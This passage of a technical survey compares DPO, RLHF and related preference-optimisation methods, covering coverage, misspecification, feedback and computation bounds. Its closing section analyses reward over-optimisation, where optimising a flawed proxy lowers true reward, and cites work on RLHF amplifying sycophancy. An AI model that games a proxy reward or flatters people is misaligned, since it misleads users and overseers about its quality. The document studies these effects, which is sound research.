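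Song and colleagues' remedy, HyPO, adds a KL penalty to DPO and estimates it on the policy's own responses, which need no labels. They tested it on Reddit summaries with Pythia-2.8B. With GPT-4 as the judge, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5 per cent, compared with 44.4 per cent for DPO. It also stayed closer to the reference model, with a KL divergence of 49 nats compared with 69 for DPO. PPO's win rate in earlier work with a similar set-up was higher than HyPO's, and Song and colleagues accept that coverage may not explain the whole advantage of reinforcement learning.

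### Why both probabilities can fall

Researchers often find that DPO lowers the probability of the preferred response as well as the rejected one. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, trace this to the loss, which doesn't change if the log probabilities of both responses fall by the same amount. Once the gap between the two log probabilities is large enough, the gradient nearly vanishes, so further training does little to raise the probability of the preferred response again.

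Because a language model shares its parameters across responses, a DPO step that lowers the probability of the rejected response can also lower that of the preferred one. If each response had its own independent score, the step would always raise the preferred response's probability. When the two responses begin with the same words, the probability of those words cancels out of the loss, so training can lower it without increasing the loss.

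Guo and colleagues show that DPO's loss over all possible pairs has the same gradient as the sum of two terms. The first raises or lowers each response's probability according to how often it is preferred to the others. The second keeps the policy near the reference model and doesn't depend on preferences. Ordinary DPO computes the second term only on the labelled pairs, which leaves the total probability of the labelled responses undetermined. Their method, PRO, restores the missing part with little computation by treating all unlabelled responses as a single response, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled ones.

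Lowering the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected response can be correct. In the four-response example at β = 1, π* lowers A from 0.50 to 0.15 and B from 0.30 to 0.24, even though people prefer B to A. If the data contain only comparisons of A and B, a method that reaches π* must lower both, and it can reach π* only if the network generalises correctly to C and D. Suppose the network has one adjustable parameter, θ, which raises the log odds of B, C and D over A by θ, 2θ and 3θ. The A-B comparisons then fix θ at its correct value, and D rises from 0.05 to 0.29 even though it never appears in the data. D would rise just as much if it were a terrible response.

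Song and colleagues saw both outcomes in simulations. In one, 16 shared features described 100 responses, and the preference pairs came from only half of those responses. DPO and reinforcement learning both lowered the probability of the preferred responses and raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data. With 500 unrelated responses, DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half, whose rewards could be arbitrarily bad.

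### When a model class is too small

Shi and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons between responses from the reference model, and ask which method gets the higher objective under the true reward when the second condition fails:

| Reward model can represent r | Policy network can represent π* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both reach π* |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better |
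| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Equal if the two classes match, otherwise either can win |

In the second row, the two methods choose policies by different criteria. RLHF first learns the correct reward, then finds the best policy the network can represent. DPO finds the policy whose implicit reward best predicts people's choices. In the third row, RLHF optimises the wrong reward, a problem DPO avoids because it doesn't need a separate reward model.

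The second row probably describes the more common situation when the two networks are similar in size. A reward model has to score finished responses, but a policy that generates text token by token also has to reflect the value function, which depends on everything that could come next. However, developers often use a reward model much smaller than the policy. Shi and colleagues cite a 6-billion-parameter reward model used to train a 175-billion-parameter policy.

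The extra structure in the policy also increases the amount of data DPO needs. Shi and colleagues study a task with two-token responses in which only k of d features affect the reward of the first token. With n comparisons, reward learning can use this sparsity to reduce the squared error to about k log(d)/n, while DPO's error stays at about d/n because the value function depends on all the features. For k = 10 and d = 1,000, DPO's error is about fourteen times larger. However, achieving the lower error requires an estimator that is generally hard to compute. The efficient alternative guarantees only the square root of k log(d)/n, which is worse than DPO's bound once n exceeds about 14,000, ignoring constants.

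### DPO with unlimited data and a worse policy

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show how badly DPO can do in the second row. DPO chooses the implicit reward, among those the network can express, whose predicted choices are closest to people's real choices. Closeness is averaged over pairs, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. These weights don't matter if the network can express the true reward, but otherwise they can determine which reward DPO chooses.

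Their example has three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a reference model that gives each a probability of 1/3. The policy has a single parameter θ and is proportional to (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1), so raising y₁ relative to y₃ necessarily lowers y₂. Now let nearly all the comparisons be between y₁ and y₃. People prefer y₁, by a reward gap of 1, and DPO fits this by setting θ = 1/β. Gopalan and colleagues analyse large values of β, but the failure is easy to calculate at β = 1 as well:

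| Policy at β = 1 | y₁ | y₂ (best) | y₃ | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, almost all pairs y₁-y₃ | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each pair | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| RLHF with the correct reward | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

With the lopsided data, DPO reverses the order of the two best responses and ends up with a lower mean reward than the untrained model. This happens even though the reference model covers every response well, so good coverage isn't enough to prevent it. But the reversal depends on an unusual dataset. If the pairs were sampled from this reference model, they would appear in equal numbers, and DPO would move the policy in the right direction but not far enough.

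Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds a trainable correction to the implicit reward of each labelled response. The corrections may vary only in ways that have no first-order effect on the RLHF solution. In the example, y₁ and y₂ must share a correction, while y₃ can have its own. AuxDPO then fits the true reward gaps exactly at θ = −1/(2β), whatever the mix of pairs, as long as each kind of pair appears. At β = 1 this gives the policy (0.19, 0.51, 0.31). Its probabilities are in the right order, but it does not reach the RLHF policy because the first-order approximation is accurate only for large β.

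The AuxDPO experiments also included Llama-3.1-8B trained on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro. Accuracy was 25.4 per cent before training, 27.1 after DPO and 39.3 after AuxDPO. Training on preference pairs made from MMLU-Pro questions instead gave 46.6 per cent with DPO and 52.0 with AuxDPO. These are large gains over DPO, but without an RLHF run they don't show that AuxDPO produces a policy close to the RLHF policy.

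### Fixed data and fresh responses

Ordinary DPO learns offline from a fixed set of comparisons, while PPO learns online by scoring responses that the current policy has just generated. Online versions of DPO generate new responses, have a person or a reward model label them, and apply the usual DPO loss.

In 2024, Xu and colleagues compared these options using models that are now old. The table shows the percentage of answers from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that were safe, and the percentage of programming problems that a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama solved. On APPS, each model had five attempts per problem. On CodeContests, it wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten.

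| Test | Before preference training | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF, safe answers | 52.1 | 95.8 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| APPS, introductory problems | 38.6 | – | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| CodeContests | 15.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 22.4 |

PPO's answers on SafeRLHF were also much more helpful than those of either version of DPO. DPO reached 95.8 per cent after extra fine-tuning and the removal of ambiguous pairs. Without those steps it reached 55.4 per cent. Fine-tuning alone, on safe answers from the preference data, raised this to 71.8 per cent, which fits the coverage explanation.

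PPO's lead depended on careful tuning. With small batches and without advantage normalisation, it solved 18.0 per cent of the introductory APPS problems, fewer than the model it started from. The tuned version also slowly updated the reference model towards the policy, so PPO's higher scores are not evidence that it came closer to π* for the original reference model.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Google DeepMind, 2024) also found a clear advantage for online methods, which differences in the coverage and quality of the offline data could not convincingly explain. Offline training produced policies that were better at telling which of two responses people prefer but worse at writing good ones, and online training did the reverse. This casts doubt on the idea that a policy with an accurate implicit reward must also generate well.

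Fresh responses can also make DPO converge faster to the same policy. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, analyse a policy with one adjustable score per response, rewards between 0 and 1 and exact gradients. If training picks pairs uniformly, the largest error in the implicit reward gaps after T steps is at most 0.588^T. This bound shrinks by a fixed factor at each step, which is called linear convergence. Their mixed sampler lowers the bound to 0.611^(2^T − 1), which gives quadratic convergence, where the number of correct digits roughly doubles at each step. The guaranteed error falls below one in a million after 27 steps with uniform sampling and after 5 with the mixed sampler.

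The speed-up comes from correcting a distortion in DPO's gradient. The update for a pair is proportional to σ(true gap) − σ(implicit gap), and σ flattens out for large gaps, so the update is too small for responses that differ a lot. The mixed sampler compensates by drawing each pair with probability proportional to 1/σ′(z) = 2 + e^z + e^(−z), where z is the pair's implicit gap. It does this by combining uniform pairs with pairs that match a response favoured by the implicit reward against a disfavoured one. With the right step size, the error after an update is proportional to the square of the error before it.

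With noisy gradients, the theory guarantees only that the error falls to a level proportional to the noise, so we shouldn't expect quadratic convergence in real training. A practical version of the sampler still improved on ordinary DPO by 7.4 per cent on a safety dataset.

Shi and colleagues prove that, even with a better sampler of this kind, online DPO can remain worse than RLHF when the reward model is correctly specified but the policy network is too small. When the reward and policy classes are misspecified in the same way, online DPO can beat both RLHF and offline DPO. In that comparison, online DPO receives new preference labels for its responses, so part of its advantage comes from extra human feedback.

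### If judging is easier than writing

The online advantage is harder to explain without new human feedback. A reward model trained on the original comparisons can only pass on information from those comparisons, and sampling from the policy adds no information about what people want. Swamy and colleagues tested experimentally whether the advantage persists under these conditions.

One experiment compared offline and online training of Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. Both methods used DPO's loss, so the optimiser could not explain any difference. The offline version learned from the human comparisons. The online version used a reward model trained on the same comparisons, starting from the same fine-tuned model, to score 25 sampled summaries per prompt, and learned from the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points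 higher at every dataset size tested.

Several explanations for the online version's advantage did poorly in further tests. Nearly tripling its number of prompts barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples make optimisation easier. An additional online round still improved on the offline policy when all the original comparisons came from a single model, so diverse training data wasn't essential. The reward model also predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did, despite having the same data and nearly the same network.

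Swamy and colleagues propose that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one, and that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples. RLHF first finds a simple reward and then considers only policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO has to search among all policies, including many that correspond to no simple reward. They found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of N summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy. Under their hypothesis, RLHF's advantage over DPO should disappear with unlimited data.

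They tested the idea on two tasks where judging should be about as hard as writing. The first was writing two-word summaries. The second rewarded overlap with a human-written summary that the model couldn't see, so judging a summary accurately would require knowing the human one. An extra round of online training, starting from the offline policy, added only about 1 point of win rate on the first task and nothing on the second, although it had helped in all the earlier tests.

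These results fit the theory, but they are also consistent with other explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full ones, so a preference dataset covers them better, which would also narrow the gap under the coverage explanation. On the overlap task, the learned reward model may have been poor, and RLHF loses its advantage in that case according to Shi and colleagues' table. The best evidence for the theory is probably the reward model's better predictions on held-out pairs, because those pairs come from the same distribution as the training data.

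In the 2026 version of their paper, Shi and colleagues test the table's predictions on GPT-2 Large, with an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. RLHF did better than online DPO when it had the true reward and the policy was weakened by freezing the first half of its layers. Online DPO did better when the policy was fully trainable and the reward model could adjust only its last layers. When both were weak, RLHF did worse, which they attribute to the reward model being the weaker of the two. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, an ordinary reward model needed less data than DPO to learn people's preferences. The results confirm the direction of the predictions, but the model has only 774 million parameters, so they give little idea of how large the gaps would be in a current system.

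## How much feedback is needed, and does saving feedback cost computation?

A developer who doesn't know the rewards in advance needs feedback as well as computation. Feedback may come from people who score or compare responses, or from a slow program such as a proof checker. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) measure the two separately. T_data is the number of reward queries, and T_comp is the number of responses drawn from the model. For example, a developer could draw a million responses and have people score only a hundred of them.

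The amounts of feedback and computation needed both depend on how close the resulting policy must come to π*. Foster and colleagues measure this by regret and count a method as successful if its regret is at most ε, which is equivalent to a reverse KL from π* of at most ε/β.

### Why the penalty saves feedback

A learner can estimate the rewards from noisy scores and then compute the exact solution for its estimates. In the four-response example at β = 1, overestimating D's reward by 0.2 leads to a regret of 0.0044. Halving the error to 0.1 cuts the regret to 0.0011, a quarter as much. More generally, for small errors, the regret is about the variance of the reward error under π* divided by 2β. The average of n noisy scores has an error of order 1/√n, so the regret falls as 1/n.

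Without the penalty, the loss is proportional to the error itself. If one response is better than another by 0.1 and the estimates reverse their order, the learner always gives the worse response and loses the full 0.1. With half the error, it can still lose 0.05 on a closer pair. The worst-case regret therefore falls only as 1/√n.

The difference arises because the KL penalty makes the objective strongly concave in the policy's probabilities. The objective curves downwards in every direction around π*, so a policy close to π* loses very little. But even the expected reward alone isn't concave in a network's parameters, as *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) notes for a model whose training only adjusts weights on fixed features. Strong concavity therefore reduces the feedback a learner needs but doesn't make the optimisation easy.

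### Learning from a simulator or from fixed data

Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, finds the exact rate for an agent that moves between a finite number of states and earns between 0 and 1 at each step. The agent knows the rewards but not where its actions lead, and a simulator lets it try any action in any state. K is the number of state-action pairs, and H is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter. To reach a regret of ε from every starting state, the agent needs about

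K H³ / (ε × max{ε, β})

trials, ignoring logarithmic factors. No algorithm can manage with fewer in the worst case, provided that ε is below roughly the smaller of H and H²/β. Some such limit is necessary because the regret of the reference policy is never more than H³/(8β), so with a large enough β the agent needs no data at all.

When ε is smaller than β, the number of trials grows as 1/ε. Otherwise it grows as 1/ε², as it does without a penalty. At β = 1 and ε = 0.01, the penalty reduces the number of trials by a factor of 100, because π* is an easier target than the highest possible reward. A developer who uses the penalty only to find the highest reward to within ε needs a β of about ε/H or less, which brings back the 1/ε² rate.

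Learning from fixed data is harder because the learner can't choose what to try. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, measures how well the data cover π* with a number C, the largest ratio of how often π* takes an action in some state to how often that state and action appear together in the data. When C ≥ 4 and ε is small, every method needs on the order of KCH³/(ε × max{ε, β}) samples in the worst case. A pessimistic method, which lowers its value estimates for actions with little data, achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors when β ≥ 1.4H and the data come from a fixed distribution. For smaller β, its general guarantee has H⁴ in place of H³.

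The condition β ≥ 1.4H makes the penalty very strong. The total reward is at most H, so if every action had a deterministic outcome, as adding a token to a text does, π* could make a response at most e^(1/1.4) (about 2) times as likely as it was under the reference policy. Developers usually want a much bigger change.

These rates fit an agent in an unpredictable environment better than a model that writes text. The effect of adding a token is already known, but the developer doesn't know the reward. The closest match to this setting in Liu's survey of earlier results treats a whole response as one action, so H = 1. The number of samples needed from the reference policy is then about KC/(ε × max{ε, β}), where K is the number of possible responses. K is too large for text to collect that many samples, so feedback on one response has to be informative about others.

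### Sharing feedback between responses

Foster and colleagues study linear softmax policies, perhaps the simplest class that allows this. Each response has a list of d numbers φ(x, y), called features, and a policy has d weights θ:

π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩/β),

where ⟨θ, φ⟩ is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. If the true reward is such a sum with weights θ*, then π* is the policy π_θ*. In the four-response example, one feature with the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 is enough. Scoring A and B then reveals the weight, and with it the rewards of C and D.

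The learner doesn't know the features in advance. It learns about the model by calling a sampling oracle, which returns a response and its features. The weak oracle samples only from the reference model, while the strong oracle samples from π_θ for any θ the learner chooses. T_comp counts these calls, so it gives a lower bound on an algorithm's running time.

### Waiting for a good response to appear

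Online DPO, which draws both responses in each pair from the current policy, can waste a lot of feedback. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* with an example that has only two possible responses. If the reference model almost never gives the better one, nearly every pair consists of the worse response twice, and comparing a response with itself gives no information. For small β, the regret can stay above 1/8 for ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds. That is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01 but only 6 at β = 0.05, so the guaranteed waste is serious only when the KL penalty is very weak. Comparing the two different responses directly could identify the better one with a modest number of comparisons.

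For linear softmax policies with rewards between 0 and R_max, Foster and colleagues give the corresponding lower bound on online DPO's feedback as

T_data ≳ min{coverage coefficient, exp(R_max/β)},

even when d is small. Online DPO pays for feedback on the responses it draws while it waits for a good one to turn up.

Xie and colleagues' method, XPO, makes the model explore deliberately. It compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference model, and adds one term to DPO's loss:

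α Σ_i log π(ỹ_i | x_i),

where the ỹ_i are the earlier responses from the reference model and α is a positive constant. Minimising the loss now pushes down the probability of these familiar responses.

This is a form of optimism. For an exact solution, β log(π/π_ref) equals the reward minus β log Z. If the probability of a familiar response falls while its reward stays the same, Z must rise, which assumes there are better responses elsewhere. Among policies that fit the comparisons about equally well, XPO therefore favours those that imply a higher attainable value. The model then generates the responses assumed to be better, and the next comparisons either confirm the assumption or correct it.

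With linear softmax policies and numerical scores, XPO needs on the order of d²/ε² reward queries, however rare good responses are under the reference model. Comparisons are less informative than scores when the reward gap is large, because people then choose the same response almost every time. Xie and colleagues' bound on the regret from comparisons contains a factor of exp(2R_max), which is about 400 for R_max = 3. The number of comparisons needed to guarantee a given accuracy under this bound grows with the square of that factor, or about 160,000.

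The added term also makes the loss harder to minimise. For linear softmax policies, DPO's loss is convex in θ, so any local minimum is also global. The logarithm of π_θ is concave in θ, so adding it can create local minima that are not global. The loss becomes convex again if β is large compared with R_max, but online DPO needs little feedback in that case anyway.

### One rewarded response among many

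XPO shows that a learner does not need coverage if we count only feedback. Foster and colleagues prove that computation still depends on coverage, using an example with a single prompt and Y possible responses. The reference model nearly always gives one particular response, occasionally gives a hidden response y*, and never gives any of the others. The reward is 1 for y* and 0 for everything else. The feature vector of y* is a random direction θ* in d-dimensional space, and the feature vectors of all other responses are zero.

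Take β = 0.05 and d = 8,000, and let y* have a reference probability of e⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 22,000. The exact solution gives y* more than 99.99 per cent of the probability, and a learner that never finds it has a regret of about 0.5. The learner can search in three ways:

- It can ask for the rewards of arbitrary responses until one of them earns 1. This takes a number of reward queries proportional to Y, which is astronomical for text.
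- It can draw from the reference model until y* appears, which takes about 22,000 draws.
- It can guess a direction θ and draw from π_θ. In 8,000 dimensions, a random guess typically changes the probability of y* by a factor of only about 1.25. The chance that it raises that probability by a factor of e or more is at most e⁻¹⁰.

Combining these strategies doesn't help much. Any successful algorithm needs at least Y/8 reward queries or, up to a constant factor, at least

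min{exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), coverage coefficient}

draws from the model, even with the strong oracle. Once y* appears, though, its features reveal θ*, and a single reward query confirms that it is the right response. The task needs almost no feedback and a great deal of sampling.

Unlike the worst-case hardness of sampling with a known reward, this bound doesn't depend on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP. It does assume that the learner can get information about the model only by sampling from it. If an expert provided y* as an example, the learner wouldn't need to search for it. The learner might also do better if it had access to the log probabilities of responses, a case that Foster and colleagues leave open.

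### Filtering before asking for feedback

SpannerSampling, the algorithm that Foster and colleagues propose, needs about as little feedback as XPO and only the weak oracle. It works as follows:

1. For each prompt, draw many pairs of responses from the reference model and compute the difference between their features.
2. If the pairs scored so far say little about a difference in that direction, pay for scores for both responses and move on to the next prompt. Otherwise, discard the pair.
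3. After enough prompts, fit θ by least squares to all the differences in scores.
4. For a new prompt, draw one response from the reference model and another from the reference model tilted by the estimated rewards. Treat the estimated reward gap as zero in any direction that the pairs from step 2 don't cover. Score both responses, add them to the data and return to step 3.

The test in step 2 limits how much feedback the algorithm needs. If there is only one feature and each pair differs by 1, then after n scored pairs the uncertainty about the next one is about 1/√n. With a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm stops requesting scores after about 100 pairs, even if it draws a million more. With d features, it needs enough scored pairs to cover d directions, but that number still doesn't depend on how many responses it draws.

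Treating uncertain gaps as zero in step 4 keeps the computation at roughly the coverage coefficient of π* for most prompts. The tilted policy comes from rejection sampling, and the computation this takes depends on how far the policy moves from the reference model. Otherwise, a wrong θ could favour responses far rarer than those π* favours, and rejection sampling would take far too long.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the guarantee for a regret of ε is

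T_data ≈ (R_max²/β) × d²/min{ε, β},

T_comp ≈ coverage coefficient × (R_max²/β²) × T_data².

With R_max = 1, β = 0.1, d = 10 and ε = 0.01, this comes to about 100,000 reward queries, compared with a million in XPO's bound. SpannerSampling benefits from the faster 1/ε rate that the KL penalty allows. However, its computation bound is 10¹² draws times the coverage coefficient, which is far too many to be practical for a problem with ten features. These are upper bounds, and the algorithm may need much less, but so far the result is theoretical.

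SpannerSampling also doesn't produce a trained network. Its final policy still uses rejection sampling, so the number of draws needed for each response to a user is on the order of the coverage coefficient.

### Why a better loss is not enough

For linear softmax policies in the worst case, Foster and colleagues rule out the simpler plan of keeping the usual training loop and inventing a better loss than XPO's. They call an algorithm "proper" if every response it submits for scoring is drawn from some π_θ. A method that chooses θ by minimising a loss and then scores responses drawn from π_θ is proper, whatever the loss. Online DPO and XPO are both proper.

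If the randomised exponential time hypothesis holds, no proper algorithm can keep its feedback polynomial in d, 1/β and 1/ε while also keeping its running time polynomial in d, 1/ε and exp(1/β). The hypothesis is that SAT takes exponential time even for algorithms that use random numbers. SpannerSampling, which is not proper, meets both bounds.

The construction again encodes a logic problem in the features. Each informative response corresponds to one clause of a formula, and θ corresponds to a true-or-false assignment to its variables. Unless the assignment satisfies a large share of the clauses, π_θ almost always gives an empty response, whose score is useless. Finding an assignment that satisfies that many is a hard problem, so a proper algorithm uses its feedback on empty responses. SpannerSampling can draw the same empty responses and discard them before requesting a score.

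| Method | Feedback | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | Can grow with the coverage coefficient | Two draws per scored pair |
| XPO | About d²/ε² | No efficient implementation for every case |
| SpannerSampling | About d²/(βε) when ε ≤ β and R_max = 1 | Polynomial in the coverage coefficient and d |

Saving feedback takes more computation, but the extra computation needn't be exponential if the algorithm may choose which responses to score. Developers can easily allow this in practice by generating more responses than they need scored and sending raters a varied selection. The impossibility result is also a worst-case result, so XPO's loss may be easy enough to minimise on real problems, as many non-convex losses in deep learning are.

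### Exploring token by token

Foster and colleagues' second algorithm, MTSS, needs a number of draws polynomial in the token-level coverage coefficient, which can be exponentially smaller than the coefficient for whole responses.

The algorithm learns the policy backwards, from the last token to the first. At each position, it collects beginnings of responses whose values it can't yet predict, has the model continue them, and uses the rewards to fit the weights for that position. This requires going back to a chosen beginning and trying a different continuation, which is simple with a language model. Liu cites a 2026 result by Rege showing that a learner that can only start fresh responses from the reference model, with a constant number of reward queries, may need a number of draws that grows exponentially with response length.

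The saving requires the strong assumption that the next-token probabilities of π* are themselves linear softmax policies. This means that β log V, where V is the value function, is linear in the features up to a shift that doesn't depend on the next token. A linear reward doesn't guarantee this. The value function can also be the hardest part of the exact solution to compute, so the assumption removes much of the difficulty. Foster and colleagues present MTSS as a proof of concept, and it scales much worse than SpannerSampling in the other quantities. However, its bounds don't depend on the vocabulary size, so a step could also be a sentence or a lemma in a proof.

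### From linear features to real networks

A linear softmax policy corresponds to a network in which training changes only the last layer. For a model with 4,000 internal features and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that layer has 200 million weights, so d is 200 million and d² is 4 × 10¹⁶. A guarantee of that size can't explain why real alignment works with a few hundred thousand comparisons. Presumably far fewer directions matter for the reward, but this would have to be proved. Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that fine-tuning changes a deep network so little that it behaves almost linearly in its parameters. In that case the linear analysis would be more relevant, but d would be the number of parameters.

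The lower bounds also apply to any method meant to work for every policy class, since it must work for linear softmax policies too. A particular network on ordinary prompts may still be easier than the constructed cases. SpannerSampling is harder to extend beyond linear softmax policies because it must measure whether a new response points in a new direction, and Foster and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this for transformers. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) tests exploration based on a model's internal representations, both when generating responses and during reinforcement learning.

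Xie and colleagues prove XPO's feedback guarantee for any policy class that contains π*, not just linear ones. The amount of feedback needed depends on the logarithm of the number of policies and on how well the best possible data distribution could cover them all. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) starts with linear softmax policies and uses them to motivate coverage conditions for general classes. The theoretical results on feedback are therefore closer to real networks than those on computation.

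### When the network cannot represent the target

All these guarantees assume realisability. This assumption matters when training an ordinary network to imitate a slow sampler for π*, such as SpannerSampling's final policy. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study how much worse this imitation gets when no network in the class matches the target. They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance, which ranges from 0 to 2 and is the sum over responses of (√p − √q)², where p and q are the response's probabilities under the target and the network.

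The usual way to imitate is next-token prediction, which maximises the log probability of each token in the sampled responses. When the model class is limited, this can select a bad model even with unlimited data. Suppose responses have 1,000 tokens and there are two candidate models. The first matches the target perfectly except on 0.1 per cent of responses, where it loses 1 nat per token. The second loses 0.0009 nats per token on every response. Their average losses are 1 nat and 0.9 nats per response, so next-token prediction selects the second model, even though its squared Hellinger distance from the target is about 0.40, compared with 0.002 for the first.

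Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the error of next-token prediction can exceed the best error in the class by a factor that grows in proportion to the length H. Adjustments to the loss make it more robust, but no method that adds up separate losses for each token can avoid a factor of order H in the worst case. (In their construction for this general result, the best error is exponentially small, so the damage there is tiny in absolute terms.)

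The data contain enough information to do much better. Another estimator keeps the factor constant at any length by comparing the probabilities of whole responses under every pair of candidate models. It is impractical to compute, and Rohatgi and colleagues give evidence that no efficient algorithm can achieve a constant factor. They consider models that predict each token from fixed features, and assume that learning parities with noise is hard. This is the problem of finding a hidden set of bits from noisy reports of whether the number of ones among them is odd or even, and some cryptography relies on its difficulty. Under that assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor that grows more slowly than every power of H. The result doesn't rule out a factor such as √H.

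When there are only two possible tokens, a learner can use more computation to improve accuracy by predicting blocks of K tokens at once. This reduces the factor to about H/K, but the running time grows exponentially with K. For fixed K, the running time is still polynomial.

These results are about imitation, so they don't directly bound the regret of a policy trained with reinforcement learning. The hardness result also doesn't apply when the learner has access to the target's next-token probabilities, such as when a small model imitates a larger one. For π*, however, computing those probabilities requires the value function.

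## Does solving the objective exactly make over-optimisation better or worse?

More exact optimisation reduces the optimiser's error but not the errors in the proxy reward, and it lowers the true reward if the proxy is bad enough. Because the exact solution has no optimiser error, any fall in its true reward must come from the proxy, which helps to separate the two kinds of error.

### The slope of the true reward

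Fix a prompt, write r for the proxy reward and r_true for the true one, and let s = 1/β. As β falls, the exact solution traces a path away from the reference model. It is proportional to π_ref exp(s r), and the derivative of log Z with respect to s is the average proxy reward, so

d log π*(y)/ds = r(y) − E_π*[r].

Multiplying by π*(y) r_true(y) and adding up over all responses gives

d E_π*[r_true]/ds = E_π*[r_true r] − E_π*[r_true] E_π*[r] = Cov_π*(r_true, r).

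The true reward rises while its covariance with the proxy reward, measured over the current policy's responses, is positive, and falls once that covariance turns negative. Testing a reward model on ordinary responses measures the covariance at the start of optimisation and may be of little use for predicting what happens later. If the proxy is perfect, the covariance is a variance, which is never negative, so exact optimisation can't lower the true reward.

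The formula applies to any property of a response. If a yes-or-no trait such as flattery occurs with probability p, the slope is p(1 − p) times the gap in average proxy reward between responses with and without the trait. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) finds that the exact solution and best-of-N both amplify a trait that is over-represented among high-reward responses.

### An example with no optimiser error

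Suppose ordinary responses have a reference probability of 0.89 and true and proxy rewards of 0. Good responses have a probability of 0.10, and both of their rewards are 1. The remaining 0.01 belongs to overrated responses, with a true reward of −1 and a proxy reward of 2. The exact solutions are:

| β | Ordinary | Good | Overrated | Proxy reward | True reward | KL from π_ref (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
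| No change (π_ref) | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.090 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.160 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.167 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.089 | 0.91 |
| 1/3 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 1.45 | −0.29 | 2.42 |

The covariance is 0.07 under the reference model, falls to zero at β = 0.79 and is −0.24 at β = 0.5. At β = 0.5, the proxy reward is seven times its starting value, and the true reward has returned to its starting value. The proxy overstates the reward of the worst responses by 3, which multiplies their odds by exp(3/β) compared with a correct reward. That factor is 20 at β = 1 and about 8,100 at β = 1/3. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) also finds that the effect of proxy errors grows exponentially as the penalty shrinks.

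Choosing the best β reduces the loss from optimising the proxy but doesn't eliminate it. At that β, the KL divergence is 0.25 nats and optimising the proxy earns a true reward of 0.167, while optimising the true reward would earn 0.36 at the same divergence. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same objection to relying on the KL penalty, since the policy still optimises the wrong reward under a tighter KL budget.

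An imperfect optimiser's regret doesn't show whether it will undershoot or overshoot the exact solution. Suppose a developer sets β = 0.5, so the exact solution earns a true reward of 0.089. One training run undershoots and ends at the policy for β = 0.8, while another overshoots and ends at the policy for β = 0.375. Both have a regret of 0.071 on the proxy objective, but the first earns a true reward of 0.167 and the second earns −0.145.

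### What the over-optimisation curves showed

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, produced the first careful measurements. Human labels were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people and defined the true reward. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the team trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of them. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in true reward was close to

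d(a − b d) for best-of-N, and d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-N formula peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. The team chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

Best-of-N is often close to the best possible trade-off between proxy reward and KL divergence, whereas PPO needed far more divergence for the same gain. But when Gao and colleagues plotted true reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked similar, and PPO peaked at a somewhat higher true reward. Adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the proxy reward it reached at a given divergence but didn't measurably raise the true reward. Getting closer to the optimal trade-off for the proxy therefore didn't measurably improve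 true reward, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

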